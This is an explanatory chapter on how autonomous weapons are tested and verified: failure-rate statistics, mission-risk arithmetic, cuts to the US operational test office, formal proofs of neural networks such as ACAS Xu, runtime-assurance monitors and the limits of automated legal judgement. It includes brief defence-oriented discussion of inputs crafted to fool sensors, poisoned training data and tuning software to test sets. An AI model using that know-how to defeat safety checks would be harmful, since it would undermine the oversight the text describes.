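Suppose a weapon has an unknown probability p of failing in each trial, and that one trial has no influence on another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

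(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 30 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

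To demonstrate the 1996 mines protocol's one-in-a-thousand standard by testing alone, an army would have to activate some 3,000 mines, wait four months and find that none still worked. Demonstrating the protocol's 10% standard for self-destruction would take only about 30 mines.

A weapon can also pass a test at the 95% confidence level by luck. If twenty manufacturers each submitted a weapon with a true failure rate of one in a thousand, about one of the weapons would complete 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. They may prefer to fix the fault and leave the failure out of the count, but the fix creates a new version of the weapon, and the count should start again unless they can show that the change affected nothing else.

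An ordinary test programme, even one with 3,000 trials, can fail to reveal an error rate that can kill people in a large war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq in 2003, and Patriot missiles shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. A system that made errors at that rate would have about an 86% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. The comparison is rough because it treats every sortie as a trial, though many of the aircraft presumably never came near a Patriot battery. The rate for those that did must have been higher.

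A low average failure rate can also hide a high rate under particular conditions. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly over the 256 combinations of four features gives about twelve trials for each. If every trial succeeds, the average failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But the function could still work perfectly in 255 combinations and fail about 25% of the time in the remaining one. A ship that spends the night in that combination of waves, rain, darkness and traffic would face the 25% failure rate. To establish a rate below 0.1% in every combination separately, testers would need 768,000 trials without a failure.

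No armed force will fire a gun 768,000 times in a test. Recorded data are a more practical source of large samples, particularly for simple triggers. Engineers could replay the radar tracks of a million ordinary airline flights through a gun's software and count how many would have met its conditions for firing. This would measure how often the software wrongly treats airliners as targets, which live trials on an empty range cannot do. It would not test the radar, and it would cover only the kinds of flight in the recordings.

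Developers should not see the test data in advance, because they could tune the software to pass without improving its performance on other data. For systems that use AI, the Department of Defense's manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that testers withhold from the developers. The set must contain unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data.

### From a failure rate to a number of mistakes

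Commanders need to know how many mistakes to expect on a mission, which depends on exposure as well as on the weapon. A simple estimate is

expected false engagements = encounter rate × area × time × false-trigger probability

The table uses invented figures to compare two missions for the same weapon. An encounter here means the sensor detects something that is not a lawful target. The false-trigger probability is the chance that the weapon attacks it.

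| | Small area, short time | Large area, long time |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rate | 0.2 per km² per hour | 0.2 per km² per hour |
| Area | 4 km² | 400 km² |
| Time | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Expected encounters | 0.4 | 480 |
| False-trigger probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected false engagements | 0.0004 | 0.48 |

Commanders should expect one false engagement in every 2,500 flights on the first mission and about one in every two on the second. The weapon, its software and its test record are the same in both, but the risk is 1,200 times as high on the second mission because the area is a hundred times as large and the time twelve times as long.

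It would take 3,000 clean trials to support the false-trigger probability of 0.001. To make the large mission as safe as the small one by improving the weapon, engineers would have to reduce that probability to less than one in a million, and testers would need about 3.6 million clean trials to prove that they had. At one trial an hour, that would take more than 400 years. The commander could reduce the mission's risk by the same factor by choosing a smaller area and a shorter time. Tight operating limits reduce risk by a known factor without anyone having to learn more about the weapon, which is probably the best technical argument for them.

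The estimate covers the number of false engagements but not the harm each one does. It also assumes the weapon can fire any number of times. A munition with one warhead can make only one false engagement, so the better figure for the large mission is the chance of at least one false trigger, about 38%. Twenty such munitions, each searching its own 400 km², would make seven or eight false engagements in total.

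### Where the estimate breaks down

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often have a common cause. Suppose the probability of 0.001 means that the weapon misreads one type of vessel in a thousand, every time it sees one. It will then make no mistakes in most places, but on a route where a ferry of that type passes every hour, it will fire at the ferry every hour. The average over all places is still 0.001, but the error rate on that route is much higher. Weapons that run the same software also share its flaws, so buying more of them can repeat the same error in more places.

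A common cause also weakens the test record. If testers run 3,000 trials in 30 batches of 100, and each batch uses one radar on one day in one kind of weather, the trials within a batch will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, a hundred times higher than if all 3,000 were independent. Differential testing, also in the Department of Defense's manual, runs the same input through similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It can find many errors, but not those that the systems share, as when both Patriot batteries that tracked Lieutenant White's aircraft made the same error.

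Unfamiliar surroundings can change any number in the formula. A gun that encounters 0.2 aircraft per square kilometre per hour in one sea may encounter ten times as many near an airport, and those aircraft may fly lower, turn more sharply and look more like missiles. If they do, the false-trigger probability rises along with the encounter rate. A commander who corrects only for the heavier traffic will then underestimate the risk, but if nobody ran trials near the airport, there is no measured false-trigger probability to use instead.

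Test statistics are least reliable when an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. The rule of three assumes that the weapon will meet the same mixture of situations in use as in the test, but an enemy who discovers a situation in which it fails has a strong reason to recreate it. If one input in ten million fools a sensor, random testing will almost certainly miss it. The measured failure rate will then be very low, but an enemy who finds that input can use it every time. The risk depends on how hard the weakness is to find, and trials with ordinary inputs provide hardly any evidence about that.

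The manual requires live-fire tests to include attempts to evade the system and to corrupt the data it learned from. These tests are worth doing, but a failed attempt to fool a weapon shows only that these testers did not manage it in the time they had. A narrow function is easier to defend in one respect, because it has fewer inputs for an enemy to manipulate. However, a fixed trigger has no second source of information to check its sensor against.

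### Operational testing in the United States

The quality of this evidence depends on someone independent asking for it. In the United States, that role falls mainly to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress set up in 1983. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. The armed services' test agencies run most of the trials, while DOT&E reviews their plans for major programmes and judges the results. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress recalled that the office was created because poor testing had let through rifles that jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests.

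In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilian posts. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

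GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, gives the fullest account of the effects. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though several factors contributed. In a breakdown by unit, land warfare posts fell from 19 to 4, then rose to 5 by January 2026. The total across the units rose from 30 to 45 between June 2025 and January 2026, but the later figure may include the 15 military staff the order also allowed, so the rise may not be a real recovery.

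GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including programmes they lacked the expertise to oversee. Breaking Defense reported that one of the gaps was electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. The office therefore lost expertise in one of the areas where ordinary trials are least informative.

The order also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that kept the central store of test data, and staff then had no access to the store for about two months. GAO also said the armed services might be using faster acquisition routes to avoid operational testing. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the main faster route. These details come from the passages of the audit that Warren and her colleague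 Donald Norcross quote. They want the cuts reversed and chose the passages accordingly, but GAO's own summary gives a similar picture.

The budget would reduce the office further. The Department of Defense's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) requests $112.4 million for it in 2027, down from $336.1 million in 2026 and $348.7 million in 2025. Funding for live-fire testing, which measures how well weapons survive and how much damage they do, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. The same document requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million the year before. The 2027 figures are only requests, and almost all of the $54.6 billion is separate from the regular annual budget.

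The Pentagon still plans to invest in testing. Its request for test science and technology rises from $1.7 billion to $3.8 billion, and its central fund for investment in testing grows from $808 million to $1.15 billion. Better ranges and simulators could produce more trials and more realistic ones. Someone independent still needs to review the results, because the people who build a weapon and the service that wants it both have reasons to find 3,000 clean trials convincing.

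Outsiders have also lost easy access to the findings. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. The reports were unclassified, and POGO argues that the removal appears to break laws requiring public versions. The files were still on the site in mid-August, and POGO has since published links to them. Congressional leaders were demanding an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

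A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June 2026 would write testing criteria for autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require DOT&E to make sure that these weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The statistics are weakest under those two conditions, and DOT&E would find the requirement very hard to meet with a third of its former budget.

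The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might provide more evidence than another round of trials. A gun that tracks an airliner and holds fire only because one of its firing conditions is unmet would pass any test. But an engineer who sees ten such cases in a year near the same coast learns that the profile is too loose for that area before anyone is killed.

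## Can a limit be proved or enforced instead of only tested?

Trials only sample a weapon's behaviour, so even a long record without failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero. Formal verification instead proves mathematically, before the weapon is switched on, that no permitted input can make its software break a limit. Runtime assurance adds a simple, separately checked monitor that overrides a complex component about to break a limit. Both methods work best for limits that are easy to write down, such as a zone or a deadline.

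### Proving a small rule

Formal verification starts with a property, a statement about the system precise enough for a computer to check. For example, a property might express the rule "never fire outside the zone, after the deadline or without authorisation".

Suppose the weapon has three modes: safe, armed and firing. It also has three yes/no readings, which show whether it is in the zone, whether the deadline is still ahead and whether it has authorisation. Each mode can occur with any of the 2³ = 8 combinations of readings, so there are 24 states. The rule forbids the seven in which the weapon is firing while at least one reading is "no".

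A programmer might let the weapon move from safe to armed when all three readings are "yes", from armed to firing when the sensor finds a match with the target profile, and back to safe after one shot. This looks sensible, since the weapon cannot arm without all three "yes" readings.

A model checker is a program that explores such designs. It starts from every state in which the weapon is safe and follows every step the design allows, with the readings free to change along the way, until it finds no new states. Here it soon finds a path to a forbidden one:

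| Step | In the zone | Before the deadline | Authorised | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safe |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Armed |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Armed |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Firing |

The design checks the deadline when the weapon arms but not when it fires. Testers would miss this flaw if they always presented a target within a few seconds of arming. The programmer can fix it by requiring all three readings to fire as well as to arm. The checker then reaches 17 states (eight safe, eight armed and one firing), and none of them is forbidden. More trials could not overturn this result, because the checker has covered everything the design can do, however unlikely the inputs. An enemy could falsify the readings, but no sequence of readings would make the software break the rule.

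Real software has far more states. Twenty more yes/no variables would multiply the 24 states by about a million, and position and time are numbers that can take many values. Checkers handle this by analysing large groups of states at once. Designers can help by making one small piece of code the only route to firing, so the proof doesn't have to cover the thousands of lines that decide where to fly.

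Writing the property down also forces people to decide exactly what it means. A shell fired one second before the deadline will land after it, and a gun inside the zone can fire rounds that land outside it, so the rule has to specify whether it applies to firing or to impact.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Proofs are harder for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set by training, not by a programmer. An early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises when and how to turn. Its developers had used a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft computers, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks taking up less than three megabytes.

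In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked an early prototype of these networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction it lies in, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The network has six layers between input and output, with 300 units in total. Each unit computes max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

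Each unit can be in one of two conditions, so a checker that tried every combination could face 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' program instead searched for an input that would violate the property, and split the problem into cases only when it had to. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. If the search ended without finding a violating input, the property held.

| Property | Networks where it held | Networks that violated it | Search ran out of time |
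|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties that each concern one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

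The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. The one violation in the last row was a real fault in which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers expected to correct it by retraining. A checker reports both kinds of violation in the same way, so people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

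Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had all been independent and free of failures, they would only have put the failure rate below about two in a million. The proofs cover every input in the stated range, including those between the tested points. But they took a lot of computing for such small networks, about 110 hours for the first row of the table alone. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed, and acknowledged that their results were therefore not fully guaranteed.

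### From five numbers to a photograph

Verifiers can now handle much more varied networks. Eight teams entered the field's annual competition in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, supports image-recognition networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with several sets of image classifiers. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural-network verification "an open problem".

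A typical question about an image is also much weaker than the questions about ACAS Xu. Researchers take one picture that people have labelled, such as a handwritten digit, and check whether any change to the pixels up to a small limit could alter the network's answer. If none could, the network has what they call local robustness for that picture. Proving this for a photograph of a tank would show that slight noise cannot change the label, but not that the network would recognise the same tank from behind, in snow or under branches. If the network had mistaken a tractor for a tank, the proof would show that it makes the same mistake for every nearly identical picture.

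Robustness also varies from one input to the next. In one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a change of at most 0.05 on the network's input scale that altered the advice for one encounter. For another encounter, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 would alter the advice.

ACAS Xu is easier to specify than a network that recognises tanks in pictures, because each of its five inputs has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "distance above this, speed below that" and know which encounters the rule covers. Nobody can write down which pictures show a tank, so there is no property to prove, and anyone who could write a full description would have little need for the network. Pictures also have far more inputs (40,000 for a grey picture of 200 by 200 pixels), but this is the lesser difficulty. Verifiers don't try combinations of input values one at a time, so faster computers might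 deal with the size.

Phalanx's trigger is relatively easy to specify, because "never fire at an object slower than the lower speed limit" concerns only one number. The heat and outline that set off a BONUS submunition are harder to specify, and "a lorry carrying ammunition" is harder still.

Rounding is also a problem. Verification usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a result very close to a boundary can differ from one machine to another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the 2026 rules for this reason, but concede that borderline cases still depend on how the software runs. A proof about a weapon would therefore need to cover the arithmetic of the weapon's own processor.

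### A monitor that can take over

Runtime assurance makes it unnecessary to prove anything about the complex component. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the approach, which works roughly as follows:

1. The complex component, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the system could still stay within its limits after that action.
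3. If it could, a switch lets the action through. If not, the switch gives control to a backup.
4. The backup carries out a safe fallback, a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no braking could now prevent it. A car at distance d from the wall, moving at speed v and able to slow down at rate a, can stop in time only if

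v² ≤ 2ad

At that speed, about 45 metres a second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs roughly 125 metres to stop, so the monitor must brake while the car is still well within its limit.

If the monitor and backup are sound, the guarantee holds whatever the complex component does, so engineers can retrain or replace that component without repeating the proof. This is a large advantage over verifying the network itself. The monitor has to be much simpler than the component it watches. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a simple safety controller and the mechanism that lets it override the main controller as "a small trusted base".

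This design has drawbacks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each use. The monitor and backup must also run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating system fault can crash both, which is a good reason to put them on separate hardware. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor introduces more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise against using one where a simple controller would do, as may be the case for the simplest guns.

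For weapons, the main limitation is that a monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can check whether a weapon is inside its permitted zone and time limit, but to check whether the object ahead is a tank, it would need its own recognition system, which would also need checking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends runtime assurance from steering to perception, and favours different algorithms or sensors because duplicates of a learned component tend to share its faults. Two Patriot batteries showed a similar problem when both mistook the same Navy jet for a missile.

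### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in fighter aircraft since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

Here the complex component is the pilot. The monitor uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict whether it will hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system does this only at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

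In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

The test record is also good. In trials that ended in autumn 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters. If those recoveries were independent, they support a failure rate below about 0.2%. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and reports that it can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to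 develop the system, and a count of saves doesn't show how often it failed to act. But other forces evidently find the record convincing. The US Navy is about to install the system on two types of jet, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American ground-collision avoidance system").

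Auto GCAS shows that people will trust a machine with a fast, irreversible decision if its trigger is narrow enough. But it has advantages that weapons lack. It only has to avoid the ground, whereas a weapon's target can move, pass for something else or surrender. An unnecessary pull-up usually causes only a few seconds of discomfort, and climbing is nearly always available as a fallback because the sky above is usually empty.

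### Fallbacks for a munition in flight

A ship's gun can default to holding fire. This protects an airliner that strays into range, but if the approaching object is a missile, holding fire may kill the crew. Auto GCAS rarely involves such a trade-off. A commander who adds a monitor to a defensive gun has to decide whether it is worse to fire on an airliner or to let a missile through, and the answer may differ between open sea and a busy strait.

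A safe fallback is harder to find once a munition is in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A loitering munition can also circle, but only until its fuel runs out and it has to come down somewhere, so circling is not a lasting safe state.

A designated ditching area would help, provided the munition can always reach it. The monitor would have to end the search while

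remaining flying time ≥ distance to the ditching area ÷ speed

To use invented figures, a munition flying at 180 kilometres an hour, 30 kilometres from the area, needs ten minutes of reserve fuel to reach it, plus a margin for wind. At twice the distance, it needs twenty minutes plus the margin. Someone also has to choose the area before launch, and people may move into it after that.

During the final dive, the munition reaches a point after which it can no longer turn away, so a monitor can cancel the strike only before then. If a child runs towards the target after that, even a perfect monitor can do nothing useful except perhaps destroy the munition in the air, which scatters debris. A BONUS submunition has few options besides self-destruction from the moment it starts to fall. An ordinary unguided shell has no fallback, so every check has to happen before the gun fires.

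"Safe" in these cases means less dangerous than the intended strike. Designers can prove that a munition will always ditch in the assigned area, given enough fuel and a correct position, but they can't prove that ditching there will hurt nobody.

### What a proof leaves out

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). Formal proofs are a form of verification.

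The proof for the toy weapon covers only the reading "in the zone", so if the navigation system is wrong by 500 metres, the weapon can fire outside the zone even though the proof is correct. Runtime assurance has the same weakness because its guarantees depend on a model of how the system moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these guarantees are invalid when reality departs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for known errors, for instance by shrinking the zone by 500 metres on every side, but this works only if the error stays below 500 metres, and they need measurements to support that assumption.

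A proof that Patriot applied its programmed criteria correctly would not have saved the Tornado it shot down, because the error was in the criteria.

The law of attack is even harder to verify. A checker can verify "no more than two shots", but not "no civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage", because nobody has reduced that rule to quantities a sensor can measure. A commander can translate part of that judgement into a zone and a deadline, and a proof can then show that the software respects them. Whether the zone and deadline were lawful choices depends on what the commander knew about the place.

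### Putting mission limits on a chip

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that would turn a weapon's orders into limits the weapon cannot exceed. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with short programmable rules that fix the area, the period and the classes of target. A dedicated chip inside the vehicle would check each action against the rules beforehand and block anything outside them, even without a radio link. If the vehicle stayed out of contact, its authority to act would lapse at the preset limits. Some kinds of strike would need separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

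The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where it is likely to lose contact. Four rules run on the drone's chip, and two more run on a remote system, which checks the drone's records once the link returns.

Most of this exists only on paper:

| Part of the proposal | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Mission plan with programmable rules | Worked through for a fictional exercise |
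| Enforcement chip | Provisional patent application |
| Guarantee that authority never widens as one system delegates to another | A "design claim" that still needs a formal specification and proof |
| Resistance to tampering and forged records | No explicit threat model yet |
| Delay added to each decision | Measurements left to a later paper |
| Reduction in harm | Simulations of AI agents in progress, with no results yet |
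| Use in lethal autonomous weapons | Left to a later paper |

The area and time limits are the most credible part, because they closely resemble the toy rule and engineers already know how to check such limits. The delay could make the chip unsuitable for fast defensive weapons such as Trophy, which completes its whole sequence in less than a second. Two-officer approval would be hard to get if the link were lost, so either the strike would have to wait or the officers would have to approve it before launch, without seeing the target.

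The rule on target classes is much weaker than it looks, because the chip would rely on labels from the weapon's recognition software. The chip could block a strike on anything labelled "lorry", but if the software labelled a school bus as an armoured vehicle, the chip would let the strike through. While the weapon was out of contact, the chip would also have only the last information it had received, so it could not take account of a clinic that opened an hour later.

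Blycha and colleagues accept much of this. They leave distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and say that a weapon governed this way would still need a legal review.

Calling the limits "hardware" is also only partly accurate. The proposed chip would be physical, but its rules would come with each mission plan. It could stop faulty software from taking the weapon outside the zone, and it might stop a careless operator from doing so. But an officer with the authority to approve plans could still draw a zone ten times as large, and the chip would enforce that one just as strictly. The system would record who approved the zone, which would help an investigation.

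## What changes when a weapon must make broad judgements?

A missile-defence gun can rely on an incoming missile's speed and course because its crew can infer nearly everything they need to know from those two measurements. Other targets require more judgement, and sensors measure less of what matters about them.

| Target | What someone must judge | How quickly its status can change | What sensors can measure |
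|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Whether it will hit the ship | Rarely before impact | Speed and path, which are what matters |
| Tank | Whose it is, whether its crew is still fighting, who is nearby | Usually slowly, but at once if the crew surrenders | Shape and heat, but not allegiance |
| Truck carrying soldiers | Who is using it, and for what | Within minutes | The shape and heat of a truck, but not its use |
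| Person | Whether they are a fighter, are taking part in the fighting, are surrendering or are wounded | Within seconds | Body heat, outline and movement, but not intention |

### Tanks and trucks

A tank's legal status is usually stable enough for a commander to judge in advance. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a commander in that war would have to choose ground where every tank is hostile, as gun crews do with BONUS shells. Commanders can less easily allow for a tank crew that climbs out with raised hands, because the crew is then protected but the tank still matches the target profile.

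A target profile describes a truck's appearance, but whether the truck is a lawful target can depend on how it is being used. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. If the trip takes 40 minutes and the truck spends the rest of a 12-hour day delivering food, a weapon that came across it at a random moment that day would find a lawful target about one time in eighteen.

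Designers could add more features to the profile, such as travelling in convoy, at night, without lights and towards the front. Fewer civilian trucks would then match it, but families fleeing an air raid may also drive in convoy without lights. Some objects, such as a bridge that troops are about to cross, become targets because of what the enemy plans to do with them, which a sensor cannot measure.

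Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. It does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption, so a programmer who sets a weapon to fire at 90% certainty has made a legal judgement that the treaty leaves to people assessing the circumstances of each attack.

### People

Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting can depend on motive. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the other side. The theft would look the same on camera in both cases.

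Surrender can be just as hard to recognise. The ICRC compares a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands with one preparing to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements may look much the same to a sensor. A human observer might tell them apart by what happened earlier, such as the rest of the unit ceasing fire.

Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire whenever it detected raised hands. This would save some people, but the law doesn't prescribe any one gesture of surrender, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to make one. The ICRC notes that wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. Software could easily misclassify that movement as an advance.

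If a weapon made such mistakes repeatedly, its users might also violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). The ICRC thinks this could happen with swarms that cannot recognise when someone is surrendering or wounded, depending on how people use them.

Using these weapons only where everyone present is a fighter, such as in a sealed strip along a hostile border, would remove the need to tell civilians from fighters. The weapon would still have to recognise surrender, because a soldier who crosses the strip may be defecting rather than attacking.

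Where civilians far outnumber fighters, even accurate software can select mostly the wrong people. Suppose a program labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly, and a neighbourhood contains 10 fighters and 990 civilians. The program would label nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians as fighters, so more than four-fifths of the people it selected would be civilians.

### Context in proportionality

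A weapon that recognised tanks perfectly could still carry out a disproportionate attack, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on more than the tank.

A camera may show three people in the street but not the twenty in the cellar next door. Attackers must also count indirect harm. If a strike on a tank would foreseeably wreck the pumping station beside it, they must consider what happens to people who lose their water. In the ICRC's view, such harm counts however distant or delayed it is, as long as the attacker could reasonably foresee it.

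The military advantage of destroying a target changes with the rest of the battle. Destroying a radar, for example, brings a different advantage before an air raid than after it. A weapon could adjust for this only if someone sent it updates on the commander's plans, which is impossible while it is out of contact.

Software could help with parts of the assessment, such as counting the people in view or estimating how far fragments will travel. But someone still has to decide how many civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military value of destroying that tank at that moment. Commanders can avoid much of this problem by using the weapon only where they expect no civilians and no damage to anything civilians depend on.

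### How would anyone mark the test?

Testers can calculate a failure rate only if they know the right answer in each trial. A team that launches a target drone at a ship knows where the drone is heading. If recognition software labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can inspect the vehicle to check. When a weapon must make a broad judgement, testers often have no known right answer to compare it with.

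Sometimes a judgement has a correct answer that testers cannot discover. A man filmed carrying a crate knows why he took it, but the recording does not show his reason. Testers could hire actors and tell them what to intend, but the test would measure how well the software interprets actors.

In other cases, people disagree about the answer. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon and France are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Soldiers behind the flag may still be lawful targets if their unit only wants to negotiate, so French and American testers could mark the same response differently.

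There is a similar dispute about proportionality. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers should assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole" and not only from its separate parts. Testers would have to decide how much of a larger operation to count before they could judge whether the weapon's choice was correct.

Testers could ask ten military lawyers to judge each scene and adopt the majority view. But if the lawyers split six to four, software that always followed the majority would get full marks for strikes that four of the ten considered unlawful. Leaving out the disputed scenes would produce a more dependable score but would remove the cases where judgement matters most. The results of a strike don't settle the question either, because legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and even a careful strike may kill a family.

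Testing can still expose bad systems. Lawyers would agree that a weapon must not attack a child playing in a yard, so testers can reject one that does. But even a perfect score on the clear cases is weak evidence of how a weapon will handle the doubtful ones.

Armies trust human soldiers with these decisions even though soldiers couldn't pass such a test either. Investigators can ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired, and a court can rule on a disputed case afterwards. A fault in a weapon's software is also present in every copy, whereas one soldier's poor judgement largely affects only that soldier's decisions.

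### Arkin's case for more capable machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. Even imperfect machines, in his view, could reduce civilian deaths and damage if they made fewer unlawful attacks than the soldiers they replaced.

His main reason is that machines do not need to protect themselves. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is carrying a bomb may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because an army can replace it. It also has no fear or anger to distort its judgement, and engineers can give it sensors that observe a battlefield better than human eyes. In 2024 the crew of the Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, which showed how badly people can misread a situation when they are frightened.

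This argument challenges the preference for simple triggers. A landmine hurts children partly because it cannot distinguish them from soldiers, and an anti-tank submunition will strike a tank whose crew is surrendering because it cannot detect the surrender. A weapon that could recognise more might hold fire in both cases. A simple weapon is easier to test, but it is certain to miss some of the signs that should stop an attack.

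Letting broad judgement cancel a strike but never start one could provide some of this benefit. A submunition could keep its narrow trigger, the heat and outline of an armoured vehicle, and add software that cancels the strike if it detects raised hands or a school bus. If the software wrongly cancelled a strike, an armoured vehicle would survive, and if it wrongly allowed one, the result would be no worse than with the narrow trigger alone.

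That holds only if commanders don't use the weapon more freely because they trust the extra software. Suppose the software prevents 80% of false engagements. If commanders then sent the weapon to places where it met five times as many civilian vehicles, the expected number of false engagements would return to the original level. The ICRC holds that such technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

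Arkin wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that behave more morally than people, but that this was "not a short-term goal for use in current conflict". He expected such robots to take considerable time to develop and to suit wars between states and situations of "bounded morality", rather than the counterinsurgency campaigns typical at the time. Even if robots did behave better, the dignity objection would remain, and Sparrow supports a prohibition largely on that ground.

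### Drones that follow a chosen target

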